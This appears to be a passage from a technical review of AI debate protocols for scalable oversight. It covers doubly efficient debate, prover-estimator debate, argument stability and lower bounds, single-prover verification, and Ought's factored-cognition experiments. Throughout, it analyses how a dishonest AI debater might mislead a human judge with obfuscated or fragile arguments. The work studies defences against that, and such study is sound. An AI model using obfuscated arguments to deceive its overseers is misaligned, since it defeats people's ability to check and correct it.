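An honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power if the whole argument, including every step a person might have to check, is short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved this for several kinds of problem. The honest debater then needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem.

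The PSPACE theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest debater can win without more computing power than a dishonest one, because it assumes both have unlimited computing power. The theorem can hold for a protocol even if the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution. For example, if a debate turned on whether any of 2¹²⁸ possible keys opens an encrypted file, an honest debater might have to try them all. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take about 10 trillion years. So a proof that honesty wins under perfect play doesn't show that it wins in debates between real AI systems.

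### What "doubly efficient" requires

The theorems concern a set of instructions, M, that leads to a yes or a no in T steps. The instructions may be in ordinary language, and some steps may call for a human judgment. Alice says that M gives a yes, and Bob says that it gives a no. A debate about this is doubly efficient if both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts efficiently:

- The honest debater's strategy runs in polynomial time.
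- The judge's time grows no faster than the length of the problem and the length of a single question put to a person.
- The number of human judgments grows more slowly than the problem, and ideally not at all.

The dishonest debater has no limit on computing power. Completeness and soundness here mean that the honest side wins more than half the time, whatever the other side does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result strengthens both guarantees.

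Only the judge's questions to real people count as human judgments. The debaters also need to know what people would say, but they predict it from their training. A debate can therefore involve a million predicted judgments and one real one. After training, the developer would still run debates, but without people, and would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob didn't point out a flaw.

### A contract that no lawyer reads in full

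Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of training a language model to write laws or contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge what a passage means. But paying a lawyer to read a whole contract would produce only one training example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a drafter may have motives of their own. Robert Moses wrote New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. In a debate, such a drafter would face an equally skilled opponent.

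Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses. The instructions are to decide whether a competent lawyer would accept each clause, given the client's wishes and the definitions the clause relies on, and to approve the contract only if every clause passes. If all lawyers would give the same verdicts, the debate is simple:

1. Alice writes out every step, including her prediction of the lawyer's verdict on each clause.
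2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries. If the step is a verdict on a clause, the judge asks a lawyer about that clause.
4. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

As in the debate about a circuit, Bob can find any mistake by carrying out the instructions himself. The lawyer reads one clause and its definitions, whether the contract has 20 clauses or 2,000.

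Ignoring constant factors, the theorem for this protocol gives the honest debater's time as T log T and the judge's time as *m* log T, where *m* is the length of a question put to a person. The number of human judgments is constant, and is at most one here. The judge's time depends on T only because identifying the disputed step takes about log T bits. However, *m* can be large. If a clause makes sense only alongside forty others, the lawyer has to read those too.

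A second protocol doesn't rely on the judge skipping most of the record. It uses the halving game that proves the PSPACE theorem, but the computation is now short enough for both debaters to run. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds. The honest debater again needs T log T time and the judge asks for at most one human judgment, but the judge also has to check a complete memory state in every round. If the computation uses S bits of memory, these checks take S log T time.

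### When people disagree

Lawyers don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and people may disagree about which studies have them. The debate then goes through the steps in order:

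1. Alice states the probability of a yes. For example, she might say that there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is truly random, the result is too, and neither side can steer it.
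3. Alice records a yes if the result is at most 0.75, and a no otherwise.
4. If Bob thinks the probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's last entry decides it.

A small error in a probability can pass this test, and over T steps such errors may add up. The theorem therefore requires instructions that don't magnify them too much. Instructions are K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of human answers by at most δ always changes the probability of a final yes by less than K × δ.

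Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of the same paper, illustrate the condition with two ways of summing up a survey, the average answer and the XOR, which is whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose that all 1,000 people surveyed would say no, but an estimate gives each of them a 0.1% chance of saying yes. The estimated average is then off by only 0.1 percentage points, but the estimated chance that the number of yeses is odd is 43%, when the true chance is zero. K would have to be more than 400 for the XOR. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such a statistic almost meaningless to ask for, because a mistake about one person can reverse it.

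By the theorem, when instructions are K-Lipschitz, the honest debater runs in time K²T log T, the judge runs in time K² + *m* log T, and the debate requires K² human judgments. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority result of about 130 independent debates would raise this to 99%.

If K stays constant as T grows, the number of human judgments also stays constant, but it is large. When Bob stops the debate, the judge in the proof collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150K rounded up. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. A tighter proof could probably reduce the number, but Alice's probability must be within 1/600 of the survey result, and an ordinary survey needs about 350,000 answers to measure a share that precisely. Doubling K quadruples the number of answers. Once K reaches the square root of T, the number of human judgments grows as fast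 as the number of steps, so the saving disappears.

### When Alice has to propose the solution

A client usually wants the AI to write a contract, not just judge one. In this version, Alice first presents a witness, a proposed solution that the debaters can check. Her witness might be the contract with a justification for every clause. In the caffeine example, it would be a plan for the review with reasons for each part. The debaters then use one of the earlier protocols to argue about whether the witness passes an agreed checking procedure, which has T steps.

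The theorems do not count the work of finding a witness. A prime factor of RSA-2048, for example, would be an easily checked witness that the number isn't prime, but Alice couldn't find one. A win for Bob here shows only that Alice's contract is faulty, and a good contract may still exist.

| Case | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments | How often the honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
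| Fixed judgments, halving | T log T | S log T | Constant | Always |
| Fixed judgments, full argument written out | T log T | *m* log T | Constant | Always |
| Random judgments | K²T log T | K² + *m* log T | K² | At least 60% |
| Supplied witness, fixed judgments | T | *m* log T | Constant | Always |
| Supplied witness, random judgments | K²T log T | K² + *m* log T | K² | At least 60% |

All the formulas leave out constant factors.

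The theorem on random judgments also has a Lean proof, in the code library *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. The proof covers whether the protocol reaches the right result and how many questions each party asks the human-judgment oracle, but not how much memory they use. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) described the theorem as "fairly simple" and the paper as "just a baby step".

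### What the theorems assume

Both debaters must be able to carry out the whole procedure, because nobody knows in advance which of them will have the right answer. If Alice can complete a million steps and Bob only a thousand, he may be unable to find her error. Two copies of the same model meet this condition for any procedure that the model can complete. Even then, the theorems prove only that a good honest strategy exists, and training may fail to find it.

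The debaters also need to know the procedure, and the right answer is defined as whatever that procedure gives. If the instructions for checking a contract never mention tax, a contract with a ruinous tax clause can pass even when every step is done correctly. The choice of procedure also determines how much computing power the debaters need. For example, it is feasible to test whether RSA-2048 is prime, but searching for its factors would take too much computation.

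Finally, the debaters must be able to predict the answers people would give the judge. In the theorems, all parties consult the same human-judgment oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. They leave open whether roughly accurate predictions would be enough, and what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. If most lawyers miss the danger in a certain clause, a debater who sees it will still lose an argument about it.

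### Why the machines' work doesn't shrink

These protocols save human effort but not machine effort. The lawyer reads one clause of the contract, but Alice has to justify all 2,000, and Bob may have to check them all. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that under these protocols, the coder in their code-review example would have to document how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In the original debate, the coder only had to trace the one function that the reviewer disputed.

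The difference grows quickly as the decomposition tree gets deeper, because the written-out argument includes every leaf claim, while a recursive debate expands only one path. Li and colleagues note that doubly efficient debate can reduce the human queries for such a tree to one. But with *q* subclaims per claim and *d* levels, the debaters' time still grows as *q* to the power *d*, which Li and colleagues call "infeasible in most cases".

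The protocols require this work, but they let Bob check every step himself, so when judgments are fixed he can always find the first wrong step. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, depends on large claims that nobody has yet broken down into checkable steps.

### Short reasoning with a long explanation

An AI system may reach an answer through reasoning much shorter than any version people could check, and some of its reasoning might have no such version at all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers the second objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a simple model of a computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so translating the AI's reasoning into steps that people can judge should lengthen it only polynomially.

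But even a polynomial increase can make the argument far too long to write, especially when a model has learned a shortcut from experience. An AI that has read hundreds of thousands of contract disputes might recognise at once that a certain phrase is likely to lead to a lawsuit. To justify this to a lawyer step by step, it might have to go through the disputes one by one. The worst case in the discussion is a human-checkable argument about as long as the model's entire training data. A guarantee that the debaters need only T log T steps is then useless, because T itself is too large.

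This leads designers back to recursion, which lets the debaters expand only the disputed part of the argument. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 10,000 steps, and each step takes 10,000 human-checkable steps to justify. Alice writes out her reasoning, and Bob disputes one step. She then writes out the justification for that step alone, Bob disputes one step of the justification, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. With a third level, she would write 30,000 instead of a trillion.

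However, Bob now has to know which of Alice's own steps is wrong before anyone has expanded them. If her argument is obfuscated, he can't tell, so he has to work through all 10,000 justifications, which again takes 100 million steps. Recursion reduces the writing but makes the debate vulnerable to obfuscated arguments again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether there is a model in between, where the honest debater always has an efficient strategy but nobody has to be able to write out the full human-checkable argument.

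## Why must an argument survive a few wrong steps?

Prover-estimator debate lets an honest debater beat an obfuscated argument without finding the error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the protocol in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Unlike in doubly efficient debate, nobody has to write out the whole argument. However, a debater defending a correct answer needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on a few subclaims being right.

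### Estimating instead of searching

Alice, the prover, starts by answering yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw then comes out "yes" with the probability Bob gave, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. After that, they play a series of rounds, each about one claim:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
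2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on how the draws for earlier subclaims came out.
4. A trusted source of random numbers marks each subclaim true or false with the probability Bob gave it. The combining step turns these marks into a verdict on the claim.
5. The protocol compares the verdict, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference multiplied by the stakes for that round. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse.
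6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with the judge's answer. The earlier rounds test only whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims that would all have to be true. She and Bob know that exactly one is false, but not which. In the older recursive debates, Bob had to pick one subclaim to dispute, with a 1% chance of picking the false one. Now he can say that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. He can also make his later estimates depend on the earlier draws so that exactly one subclaim always comes out false, which agrees with his view that the whole claim is false.

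Alice has to bet on whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she picks a subclaim and says that his 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she gains nothing on average. The same is true if she says "too high". If she splits the subclaim into 100 more and hides the error again, Bob can answer 99.99% for each.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the program has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. Under the new debate rules, the reviewer can doubt the code without finding a bug, and the programmer has to answer with tests. No single test has to be convincing if many tests together make it likely that the program works.

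### Why fragile arguments lose

An honest Alice also has to win against a Bob who lies. Suppose her claim is true but Bob gives it a 60% probability, and Alice says this is 40 percentage points too low. If Bob then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, the combining step returns "true" and Alice wins. To avoid this, he has to understate the probabilities of some subclaims too. Alice picks the subclaim he is most wrong about, and the next round repeats the test on it. He can keep doing this only until the judge decides the last claim.

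Bob's penalty depends on how thinly he can spread his error over the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to a given size on the subclaims can cause an error of at most ρ times that size on the claim. If ρ is 4, Bob can be 40 points off on the claim only if he is at least 10 points off on one of the subclaims. The protocol also multiplies the stakes by four each round, so a 10-point error brings the same penalty as a 40-point error would have one round earlier.

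Suppose Alice's argument is a chain of 99 true steps, and its conclusion depends on all of them. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true and assumes that at most one is false, so he gives the conclusion only a 1% chance. He is 99 points off on the conclusion but only 1 point off on each step, so Alice can win very little from him unless the stakes grow 99-fold in each round.

These estimates are almost the same as the ones that protected Bob from the obfuscated argument, where his doubts were justified. The protocol therefore has to give up on honest arguments of this kind.

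The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem and changed the definition of stability. The first definition required a small error on the subclaims to cause an even smaller one on the claim at every step. It considered only estimates that stayed close to the truth regardless of the earlier draws. The new definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ and limits only each subclaim's overall probability, so it also covers errors that Bob coordinates, like those in the chain of 99 steps.

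### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness, the guarantee that an honest Alice can win, depends on the argument being stable at every split and on Alice being able to answer every question in her own decomposition tree. In the comments on the forum post, Irving explained that the first condition would mean little without the second. A mathematical transformation can give a problem plenty of redundant evidence, but much of it may consist of questions nobody can answer.

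If both conditions hold, an honest Alice earns at least a certain minimum on average, whatever Bob does. With five levels and ρ = 4, that minimum is 1/4⁶ (1/4,096) of the stakes in the last round.

Soundness needs neither condition. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about the same minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If Alice lies on a tenth of the questions, she therefore loses about a tenth of her reward. This is a weak signal to train on, since a single payoff can be thousands of times larger than the whole reward. But a developer can still tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, because it falls below the minimum if she can't find stable arguments that she understands.

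In the proof, Bob's strategy starts with even odds on everything. Whenever Alice could find a pattern that separates his probabilities from the truth, a correction removes that pattern, and after a limited number of corrections she can't find any more. Each correction uses the true answers, so people could run this procedure only on questions they can already answer. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but training has to find it some other way, and the small models that researchers have trained under these rules did not find it.

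The strategy can also be very large. With *q* subclaims, Bob has to represent a probability for each of the 2 to the power *q* combinations of true and false subclaims. The bound in the proof grows roughly as 2 to the power 3*q*. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims, about 10¹⁸ for 20, and a 90-digit number for 99. The bound also increases with tree depth and the accuracy Bob needs, but much more slowly.

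The comparison also assumes that Bob can do whatever Alice can do. Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob might also see Alice's reasoning. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't defend against.

### Counting the errors an argument can survive

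Bob doesn't estimate probabilities in the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim and states an answer for every subclaim. Bob then checks whether the result depends too much on a few of these answers. If it does, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round. After the last split, the judge settles one leaf claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

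In the main example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be wrong or misdescribed. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking one that Alice has lied about.

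If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false answer could reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would change the result if all their answers changed. Bob gives every subclaim a weight so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this. He gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, because it takes 17 of them to change the result. The total is 66/17, or just under 4. For a large number of papers of which two thirds support the claim, it is 4.

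Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to the same weights. If Alice's result is wrong, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the result. Their weights add up to at least 1, so if all the weights add up to ρ, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

| What Alice says about 99 subclaims | False answers needed to reverse the result | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of picking a false answer |
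|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 steps are right, and the claim needs every one | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The last row is an AND, the rule behind most of the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. Under the revised definition of stability, an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. In the chain of 99 steps, the sensitivity is 99, so Bob can turn 1 point of doubt about each step into 99 points of doubt about the conclusion.

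The advantage of low sensitivity multiplies with each level of the tree. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims for five levels, the tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion. If every split has a sensitivity of at most 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of exposing a wrong answer. About 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing it. With AND at every split, the same calculation gives a single debate only a 1 in 9.5 billion chance, no better than picking a leaf at random.

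Even in the favourable case, judging 4,700 leaf claims at fifteen minutes each would take almost 1,200 hours, so a developer would need shallower trees or a model as the judge. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. The theorem assumes no errors at the leaves, so an honest Alice never loses, and a single loss proves that she is wrong. If the judge were wrong about 1% of leaf claims, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, while a dishonest Alice's real errors might cause only four or five losses.

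### Playing well against any opponent

In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that each does best by following the instructions whatever the other does. Alice's instructions are to build a stable argument and give true answers, while Bob's are to calculate the weights and draw at random.

Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, Alice, commits to a strategy and the other, Bob, then chooses his best response. Bob has a good reply to every strategy Alice might adopt, but different strategies may require different replies. If he has learned to hold Alice to her minimum payoff under one strategy, he may still lose when she adopts another, even if he answers honestly in both cases.

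This affects how a developer would train the two models. For a Stackelberg game, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent that has adapted to her current strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each player has a strategy that is best against every opponent.

The new protocol's guarantee also holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities have to be convincing only on average over the training questions, so Alice might still gain by lying about a rare kind of question. In the new protocol, repeated debates will very probably expose her on any question she answers wrongly.

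### Why fragile arguments are expensive for any protocol

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If every split in a tree of *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then to reach the right verdict with a fixed reliability, a checker must ask the black box a number of questions that grows as ρ to the power *d*. For ρ = 4 and five levels, a checker needs at least 820 questions to be right 90% of the time. If every split is an AND of 99 subclaims, the minimum is 7.6 billion.

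The proof assumes conditions that favor the checkers. Bob is honest and works with the judge, and both can see the whole tree and talk to Alice as much as they like. But they can ask the black box only a limited number of questions, so there must be some set of leaves that they are unlikely to check and whose answers, if flipped, would reverse the conclusion. Suppose a second black box gives the opposite answers on exactly these leaves. The right verdict is now different, but the checkers will usually see the same answers as before and give the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of the two boxes.

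The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, including every human answer that Bob has to predict. It therefore does not contradict doubly efficient debate, where the judge may need only one human answer.

Splitting a fragile argument into smaller steps doesn't avoid the bound. An AND of two subclaims has a sensitivity of only 2, but a tree of such steps with depth *d* has 2 to the power *d* leaves, and the number of questions needed grows at the same rate.

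### One prover instead of two debaters

An ordinary program could play Bob's part in the new protocol, since he calculates weights and draws a random number without having to judge whether Alice's answers are true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) makes the more general point that any debate in which the honest opponent's work is efficient can become a protocol with a single prover and the same guarantees.

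In July 2026, Chen and colleagues designed protocols that had only one prover from the start. These couldn't cover every computation that uses a black box, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can efficiently handle them all. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, a dishonest prover can change just one answer, and there is no opponent to point out the change.

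The first way around this is to require a robust computation, one whose result stays the same if a small share of the black box's answers are wrong. Suppose an AI system reviews a long document through a million small human judgments, and the verdict survives as long as no more than 1% of them are wrong. The most efficient protocol for this case has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the review and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
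2. Using cryptography, the prover shows that it has a list matching the fingerprint, and that the review reaches the stated verdict with those answers.
3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts the same 200 questions to people and rejects the verdict if any answer differs.

For the verdict to be wrong, more than 1% of the recorded answers must be false. The chance that 200 random checks miss all of them is about 13%, and with 600 checks it is about 0.2%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the list, even for a review with a billion judgments. But the cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that resist a prover with unlimited power, but these require more work from the verifier.

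The other way around the impossibility result is to use a black box with algebraic structure. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial over a very large set of numbers, a prover who reports a different polynomial will almost certainly give a wrong value at a random point, so one question to the black box is enough, even if the computation is fragile. This could work for a database, because mathematicians have a standard way of extending a table of data to such a polynomial. Human judgment has no known structure of this kind. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the black box in this way, because that would be like reading the code that people use to make judgments.

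Robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. In the earlier example, a verifier who picks one of the 99 papers at random has a 17 in 99 chance (17%) of picking a false answer. Bob does better by choosing only among the 66 papers that matter to the result. Chen and colleagues' protocol also needs an explicit description of the whole computation before it starts, while Alice can work out her decomposition during the debate. Their open problems include tasks whose computation nobody can describe, as is the case for many of the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

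The simplest robust computations don't need a prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a single-prover protocol on majority votes and points out that the verifier could have estimated the majority directly, with about as many samples as the protocol checks. In the largest tests, the prover did about 60 times as much computation as a direct evaluation. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier ones. Likewise, finding the majority of 99 papers requires a debate only if the judge can't tell without help whether a single paper is correct.

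### Which real arguments are stable?

Conclusions that pool a lot of evidence are often stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the condition to a routine test in scientific meta-analysis, in which researchers leave out one study at a time to see how much the overall result changes. If a drug appears to work in most of 40 good trials, one fraudulent trial shouldn't change the conclusion. If the conclusion rests on one large trial, or if the evidence is almost evenly divided, a single error can change it. So the same combining rule can give a stable argument for one question and a fragile one for another.

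Both groups think it is reasonable to require stability when people are the judges. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. This is persuasive for surveys and literature reviews, where the answers are noisy and each has little effect on the result. But proofs and contracts depend on every part. Lean can check each step of a formal proof, but there is no such checker for contracts.

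Security claims are often fragile only when they assert that a program is safe. Alice can show that a program has a vulnerability by demonstrating one, and checking that demonstration is enough, so the sensitivity is 1. To show that the program has no vulnerability, she needs every part to be safe, which is an AND over all the parts. A debate under these rules can therefore confirm a vulnerability much more easily than it can confirm that a program is safe, which developers often need to know.

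Suppose Alice finds bugs in only ten of a program's 1,000 functions. She could make a weaker claim, that no more than a tenth of the functions contain bugs. This is false only if at least 91 of her other 990 answers are false, so its sensitivity is about 11. The weaker claim may be enough for someone deciding whether the program is ready for wider testing, but not for someone defending it against an attacker who needs only one bug.

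In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed making arguments stable by having Alice support every small claim with many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. Their proof used the first definition of stability. By the newer measure, voting on each step doesn't make a long chain stable. Suppose that each of 99 necessary steps has nine pieces of evidence. A step fails if five of its nine pieces are false, so in the worst case only five of the 891 pieces are false, and a random check finds one of them 0.6% of the time, compared with 1% without voting. Voting makes each step more reliable if the evidence is independent, but the protocol can't verify that it is, and the conclusion still needs every step.

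For many questions, it isn't clear what the independent evidence would be. In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with the question of whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps wouldn't expose the dishonesty. The honest debater would have to argue from taste about which proof is natural or clear enough for a textbook, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

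### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes, whose experiments had revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in the 2025 paper. But she thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight, and she found the title's claim to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading.

Pfau asked Barnes why. He wrote that even if she already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. He also wondered whether she thought Bob's strategy was too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes replied that the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the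 honest arguments that look just like the dishonest ones.

Irving agreed with her first comment. He said he and others hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

The protocol improves on ignoring every suspicious argument, because it gives precise conditions under which an honest debater will win and rewards the debaters for meeting them. But the long chains of argument that troubled Barnes and Christiano in the physics debates still lose. The later lower bound supports Barnes on this point, since it shows that the difficulty with such arguments isn't specific to one protocol.

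One of the two hopes Barnes still saw was that the problem rarely arises in practice, either because convincing obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most things that debaters know have a short and stable argument. Her honest debaters might have done better if they had looked for independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a system that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation. It may know what a sentence means without having a short argument for it.

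The other hope is a protocol that detects when debaters could have found a flaw. Debaters could find a flaw in a proof that the primality test works, because their mathematical concepts let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but they could not find one in the argument about the factors of RSA-2048. A protocol that could distinguish these cases would accept some arguments that are both long and fragile. It would have to use knowledge that the black-box model excludes. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could provide that knowledge.

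## What is lost when each worker sees only one subquestion?

A worker who sees only one subquestion may not know the background needed to interpret it, why someone asked it, or what other workers have found. The worker may also lack a skill that the person asking has but can't put into words. The theorems about debate leave most of this out, because they treat the judge as a black box that answers whatever question it receives. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran several experiments on how well people can work this way.

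### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, Ought (2018) had people work on programming puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each person had ten minutes on a problem before the next person took over from their notes and code. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems, and solved four of them.

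This is only weak evidence against dividing up the work. Fifteen of the problems got at most four turns each, or 40 minutes. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Newcomers also tended to try to solve the problem themselves instead of preparing the next person's turn, and they needed several attempts to learn not to.

Players spent much of their time catching up. A player might open a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and spend the whole turn reading it. Players got further when someone had left them a job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The longest relay passed through 41 people, and one wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program in ten minutes.

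### Reading through a tree

Relay players could look at the whole problem if they had time. In another set of experiments that year, participants saw only one question in a decomposition tree. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

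Ought concluded that the rush made the task harder than necessary, and planned instead to limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also added participants who had all the background and could directly answer the less interesting subquestions. Its tentative view was that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing a task to dividing the evaluation of its answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking is often easier than doing and that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. In the new game, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead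 the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started another game, in which another judge chose between the two experts' answers to that question.

These trees also grew too large. One still had no verdict after more than two months, 42 subquestions, and 195 pieces of work by 22 people. Ought then had the experts agree to explore a single path and concede the rest, which made the game much more like debate. Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

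### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) next tested much smaller trees, about film reviews by Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes.
3. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Participants who had not read the review each judged a single step. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim. Others assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed.
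5. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

At least four people judged each step, and a full tree averaged about four steps. For comparison, other participants judged the claim alone, or the claim with a few quotes and no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
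| Single steps of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. Ought also chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the judgments, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. For the trees with subclaims, this meant failing a step if almost any judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being true. Under three other settings, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The experiment doesn't show that subclaims helped, because the difference between the last two rows is small and some judges in the last row saw more text.

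The trees did so badly on true claims partly because a single failed step was enough to reject a claim. If each sound step has an independent 80% chance of passing, all four steps in a tree pass only 41% of the time. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Ought studied the mistakes under a more ordinary passing mark, at which nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim, for example, was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges could have noticed, without seeing the review, that no subclaim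 connected the reviewer's excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review and no quote could show that evidence was missing.

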